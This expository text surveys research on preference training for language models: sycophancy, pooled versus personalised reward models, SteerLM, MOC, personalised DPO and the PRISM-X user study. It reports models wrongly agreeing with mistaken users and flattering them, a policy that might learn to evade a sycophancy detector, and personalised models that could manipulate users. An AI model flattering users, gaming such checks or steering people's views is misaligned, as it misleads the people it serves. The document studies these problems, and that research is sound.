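Replacing human raters with a model judge may not stop a model from learning to agree with users when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a judge whose instructions emphasised qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judge's instructions played those qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities that were likely to have this effect, and randomly selected qualities sometimes increased wrongful agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, a developer with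 good intentions could easily choose the same qualities the researchers did.

Information about the user can matter more. In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on prompts designed to elicit agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

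Developers can also train against sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a mistaken user. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β × ln(M₁/M₀), provided this value is positive. In the first version of the rent example, the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. They didn't test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

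Such a penalty needs a reliable way to detect that the user is mistaken and that the answer agrees with them. A policy might learn to avoid the words that trigger the detector while still implying that the user is right. Sharma and colleagues found a simpler adjustment. They gave the Claude 2 reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, and the answers chosen by its scores were more truthful than those chosen without that request.

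A model that never gives way can't be corrected when it is wrong, so reducing agreement isn't enough by itself. Yao and colleagues want a model to keep an answer it has good reason to hold when someone merely objects, to give more weight to credible sources, and to yield more readily when it was already unsure. Each of these abilities appeared in at least one of the 13 versions, but no version had all of them.

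## Can one model serve users who want different things?

Standard preference training combines everyone's choices into one reward, even when people want different things. Suppose 100 people compare three messages the tenant could send her landlord: a one-line text (A), a short letter (B) and a long formal letter (C). Sixty like brevity and rank the messages A, B, C. The other forty think a one-line text is rude and rank them B, C, A. A majority would choose the text over either letter, but a reward model fitted to these people's choices gives the short letter the highest score.

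### How pooling picks a winner

The table assumes people compare each pair equally often. The last column gives the rewards that best fit their choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, with C's reward set to 0.

| Message | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one-line text | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B, short letter | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
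| C, long letter | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

No set of three rewards can match all these percentages. Everyone prefers B to C, which pushes B's reward up so far that the reward model predicts only 42% of people would choose A over B, when 60% do. Without the comparisons involving C, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. Training then magnifies B's small lead. If the reference model writes the three messages equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy writes B, the short letter, about 95% of the time.

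Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this kind of fit ranks answers by the average in the table's fifth column, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead describe ordinary RLHF as majority voting in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. That description is accurate when each answer appears in only one pair, but the example shows that it can fail when pairs share answers.

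Each tenant writes to her own landlord, so the tenants don't need to compromise on one letter. If they all had to send the same message, the short letter would be a reasonable choice because nobody ranks it last.

Pooling can also do more serious harm, because choices don't show how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information annoys 80% of users, a loss of 1 point each, and helps the other 20%, a gain of 10 points each. Including it brings an average gain of 1.2 points per user, but 80% of choices favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to do that.

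The students' income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context: anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. If hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise for every answer, pooling still ranks answers by their average benefit. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from choices alone. Whitfill and Slocum later proved a similar result.

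The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the sixty people who like brevity claimed to rank the messages A, C, B, the short letter's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the text would come first with 60%. A labeller who knew how the training worked could gain influence by pretending to dislike a popular rival to their favourite.

One way to detect disagreement is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler of two versions that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, each answer has an average score μ and a standard deviation s:

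P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √( s(A)² + s(B)² ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A large s suggests that people judge the answer by different standards. The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without indicating to the reward model which were which. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each reply by the lowest 1% of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

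A developer can tell from a wide range that people disagree about an answer, but not which users want it. To give people different answers, the model needs information about each user, either from a setting the user chooses or from the user's past feedback.

### Letting the user set the balance

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that RLHF builds in values that users can't change when they use the model. Their method starts with human ratings of answers for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. A second model learns to predict these ratings and then rates a large collection of existing answers. Finally, the language model learns by supervised training to write each answer from its prompt and ratings. Users can then ask for, say, high helpfulness and low humour. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a later version with ratings for nine qualities, on a scale from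 0 to 4.

NVIDIA's researchers reported that their 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on an automatic chatbot test, compared with 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. This is a developer's claim about general quality, and it doesn't show whether the settings worked. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original training makes new answers match the requested ratings. Its revised method samples several answers from the SteerLM model and trains the model towards those that a reward model scores as good matches. Castillo and colleagues still use the original format as a baseline, fine-tuning a version of Pythia on prompts that begin with a list of attributes and their levels.

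The method that He and colleagues published in April 2026, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), uses reinforcement learning instead. The user gives each goal a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Software writes these numbers at the start of the prompt, for example 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness. During training, the researchers vary the weights and use PPO to maximise:

c₁ × (weighted sum of the goals' RLHF objectives) − c₂ × max(0, error − φ)

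The error is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights. If the weights are 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness, and the average rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, the error is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2, or 0.04. With the tolerance φ at 0.01, the penalty before multiplying by c₂ is 0.03. The penalty pushes humour down and helpfulness up, although the first term rewards more of both. Comparing rewards with weights makes sense only if the reward models' scores are on a similar scale to the weights.

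At each step, the software chooses c₁ and c₂, which also add up to 1, to find a change that improves both parts of the objective. Doing this exactly would require a separate gradient for each goal. He and colleagues approximate it with numbers that PPO has already computed, so training takes about as much computation as RLHF with a single reward. They could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card.

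The error term is needed because maximizing a weighted sum alone tends to produce extremes. He and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. Suppose he can collect ten items a day, with a weight of 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish. A day spent entirely on wood scores 6 and an even split scores 5, so he maximizes the sum by never fishing. In their test, policies trained on the weighted sum mostly let one activity dominate, while the single MOC policy stayed close to the requested mixtures.

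The researchers then trained Llama models on two pairs of goals: humour with helpfulness, and harmlessness with helpfulness. The table compares MOC with three other methods. Kendall's tau is 1 if the balance of rewards always follows the order of the weights, and hyper-volume measures how large a range of outcomes the settings match or beat.

| Method | Models trained | Kendall's tau (average) | Hyper-volume, humour and helpfulness | Hyper-volume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
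|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | One | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| PPO on weighted rewards | One per setting | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded Soups (blends models' parameters) | One per goal | 0.98 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| RiC (supervised training with rewards in the prompt) | One | 0.85 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

He and colleagues write that MOC significantly outperforms every other method on Kendall's tau, but it ties with PPO on weighted rewards, where its advantage is needing one model instead of many. The improvement in hyper-volume is large for humour and modest for harmlessness. Part of the lead over PPO may come from testing MOC at eleven settings and PPO at only five, since more settings can cover more outcomes. MOC also handled weights it had not seen in training, although these lay between ones it had seen.

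Reward models did all the scoring, and no person checked whether a setting of 0.7 for humour produced answers that felt that funny. A perfect Kendall's tau shows that the settings come in the right order, but not that they are evenly spaced. Users also have to know what they want and express it in the model's terms. The tenant may know that she dislikes long letters but not be able to say how much helpfulness she would give up for a shorter one. He and colleagues suggest a separate program that turns ordinary language into weights, but didn't test one.

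### Learning from each user's choices

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by learning what each user likes from the answers that person has chosen. Their method, personalised DPO, gives every user an embedding, a set of numbers that goes before the prompt. In their experiments, each embedding takes up the space of ten tokens but doesn't correspond to any readable words. Training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together.

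In one version, each user's embedding is a shared generic embedding plus an individual adjustment. In another, the embedding is a weighted mixture of 10 or 100 shared embeddings, so that people with similar tastes can benefit from one another's labels. If the tenant's past choices resemble those of people who like short letters, her mixture will resemble theirs.

The loss applies DPO's formula to each label twice. For a user u who chose answer w over answer l, the margin is:

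m(u) = β ln( π(w given x, u) / ρ(w given x) ) − β ln( π(l given x, u) / ρ(l given x) )

loss = −average of [ α ln σ( m(u) ) + (1 − α) ln σ( m(0) ) ]

The first term uses the embedding of the person who made the choice, and the second uses the generic embedding, written as 0. Suppose one of the forty people who dislike the one-line text chooses the short letter over it. If the margin is 0.8 with her embedding and −0.2 with the generic one, the penalties are 0.37 and 0.80. With α at 0.5, the setting Li and colleagues used in their first two tests, the loss for this label is 0.58. Over many users, the generic embedding comes to represent the pooled preference, and each user's own embedding captures how that person differs from it. New users get the generic embedding, so for them the model behaves much like one trained with ordinary DPO.

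Li and colleagues tested personalised DPO on artificial preferences. They took Reddit summaries that ten labellers had judged in OpenAI's project and changed the labels so that seven labellers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary DPO produced long summaries for everyone. Personalised DPO produced long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. The researchers count this as a success, because an empty summary is the best possible one for a user who always prefers the shorter. But a real person who likes brevity doesn't want an empty summary, so a personal reward can be overoptimised just as a pooled one can.

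In a second test, GPT-4 supplied choices for six invented users who wanted, for example, simple or expert answers. It chose the personalised model's answers over those of a model trained with ordinary DPO about 91% of the time. The personalised model also won 70% of comparisons with a model whose prompt stated the user's preference. The third test used real people's choices from the PRISM dataset, but GPT-4o judged the answers while playing the part of each user. It chose the three personalised versions over ordinary DPO in 62 to 66% of cases. That test had only 76 samples from 20 users and counted a tie as a win for both sides, so it is weak evidence that the users themselves would notice a difference.

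### Returning to the people who gave the feedback

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected preferences from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, participants described in their own words how an AI model should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models about anything they liked, their values or a controversial subject. They rated up to four replies to each opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

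Most participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and these qualities received average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should share their values, which averaged 54. The qualities they called important in the survey were only weakly related to the ones they rated highly, or gave as reasons for their choices, after actual conversations. The sample was broader than InstructGPT's group of labellers, but everyone spoke English and came through the same recruitment website, and participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

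Two years later, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, returned for the experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *PRISM-X* compared four models. The first was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences. The researchers trained the second with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices together and the third with personalised DPO on the same choices. The fourth was a Llama model with a prompt describing the user, based either on demographic details or on a summary GPT-4o had written of the person's earlier conversations and choices. Half of these prompted models had 8 billion parameters and half had 70 billion.

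Each participant typed an opening message and chose the best of four unlabelled replies, then talked to all four models for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them out of 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. They did this for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and for a new kind about emotional wellbeing. The table shows ratings and payments as differences from those for the original Llama model.

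| Model | Chosen after first reply | Rating out of 100 | Hypothetical weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised DPO | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Original Llama model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised by prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the other two, including in conversations about wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. Tailoring the model to the individual raised ratings by only 1.46 points over pooled DPO. This gain was statistically significant, but the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after the full conversation. Training on choices from a varied group of people therefore produced most of the benefit.

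The gain from tailoring was small partly because the model had little data on each user, as PRISM averages only about 18 exchanges per person. Pooled DPO may also personalise somewhat, because people who ask about the same subject often like the same kind of answer, and a model can learn to match its answers to the subject without data on the individual user. Kirk and colleagues suggest that returning participants may have raised much the same topics as in 2023, which would have helped the pooled model.

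Prompting did poorly, but this may not hold for larger commercial models, because the researchers used fairly small open models and didn't try to find the best prompts. The prompted models also wrote the shortest first replies, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the original Llama model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being chosen by 1.57. Once the researchers allowed for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely than the original Llama model to be people's first choice. Personalised DPO kept a significant advantage over the original model, while pooled DPO lost more of its lead.

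### What people rewarded

Fine-tuning changed more than length. GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on four traits. In the table below, the first column of numbers shows how much fine-tuning changed each trait, and the second shows how many rating points were associated with each extra point of that trait, with length held equal. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of how much users valued each change.

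| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per extra point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Firm opinions | −0.11 | No clear effect | – |

Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. By this estimate, concrete, relevant content contributed most to people's gains, but flattery and friendliness together contributed nearly as much. The estimate is rough because it relies on correlations, and people may have given high ratings for some related quality that GPT-5.4 didn't score. The figures also combine the two fine-tuned models, so they don't show that tailoring to individuals makes a model more sycophantic than pooled training does.

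Participants' behaviour often didn't match their stated preferences. In 72% of cases, they would pay most for the model they rated highest. But their explicit choices matched their behaviour, measured by which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote, only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random among four models. A system that learned from behaviour would often favour a different model from one that learned from ratings, though neither is necessarily the better guide to what people want.

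### Simulated users

Testing personalisation on real people is slow, so researchers often simulate users with a language model, as Li and colleagues did. Kirk and colleagues repeated their own experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, based on the person's demographic details, values and wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

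Overall, the simulated users scored the four models much as people did, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98, but they were much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time, so that is a fairer benchmark than 100%. Even the overall ranking was unreliable for the comparison that matters most here, because the version that read real conversations put pooled DPO ahead of personalised DPO.

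Some of the errors came from the order of the models. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its list best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time, although the order was random. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. Shuffling the order can largely cancel this bias, but only when researchers average over many trials.

Simulated users also tended to discuss standard topics such as work-life balance and universal basic income, while only people brought up abortion or the war between Israel and the Palestinians. As a simulated user, GPT-4o wrote longer, more polished messages than people did and flattered the models far more, scoring 3.41 out of 10 for sycophancy against people's 1.18. In real conversations, flattery by either side tended to be followed by slightly more from the other, but when a simulated user flattered a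 model, the model's next reply was less sycophantic. A test with simulated users could therefore miss a gradual build-up of flattery that occurs with real ones.

### Should models learn individual preferences?

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets a model that doesn't match any of them. On this view, a model that adapts to each user would help these people without worsening answers for anyone else, and users wouldn't have to repeat their preferences in every prompt.

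One objection to personalisation is that pooled models already work well enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users don't know what they are missing because they have never tried a personalised model. In PRISM-X, people compared the two, and the average gain from personalisation was small, at 1.46 points. This counts against the claim that personalisation brings large benefits for most people, at least with an 8-billion-parameter model and a few short conversations per user. It is weaker evidence about minorities, because the average could combine almost no change for most people with a large improvement for a few.

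Gârbacea also considers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn. PRISM-X provides some evidence against this. In that study, 92% of participants agreed that the description of an ideal AI model they had written two years earlier still reflected their views, although the share using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But these general descriptions may not predict what someone wants from a particular answer. Gârbacea accepts that some preferences, such as how much detail someone wants, depend on the situation, and argues for models that distinguish these from stable ones.

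The risk of manipulation is harder to dismiss. A model with information about someone's values and weaknesses could identify arguments that would persuade them and gradually shift their preferences to suit the company running it. Gârbacea replies that pooled training also manipulates people, by pushing everyone towards the majority's norms. That is a fair criticism of pooling, but the dangers are different because a pooled model has no profile of a user to exploit.

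Under the proposed "bounded personalization", a model could freely adapt its tone, format and level of detail, but would need extra safeguards on sensitive subjects and would have to give everyone the same facts and safety information. People who want brevity could get shorter letters, but the model could not tell the tenant that she can stop paying rent because she would like that to be true. This boundary is hard to enforce in training because people rate warmth and agreement together, so a model that learns that someone likes an encouraging tone may also learn to agree with them.

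Personalisation also raises privacy problems. Gârbacea points out that even a record of someone's preferences in style and subject matter can reveal their politics, health or finances. She wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. A personalised-DPO embedding is easy to delete, but the user's choices have also shaped the parameters that everyone shares, and nobody can read the embedding's numbers to check whether they are fair. A written profile in the prompt is easier to inspect, although the prompts in PRISM-X made answers less popular.

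The PRISM-X participants found it more acceptable for a system to use deliberate input, such as ratings or stated preferences, than to infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits (an average of 74 versus 52 out of 100). Personalised DPO can respect this preference if it learns only from ratings that users choose to give. A setting like MOC's needs no personal history, but the user has to work out what to ask for.
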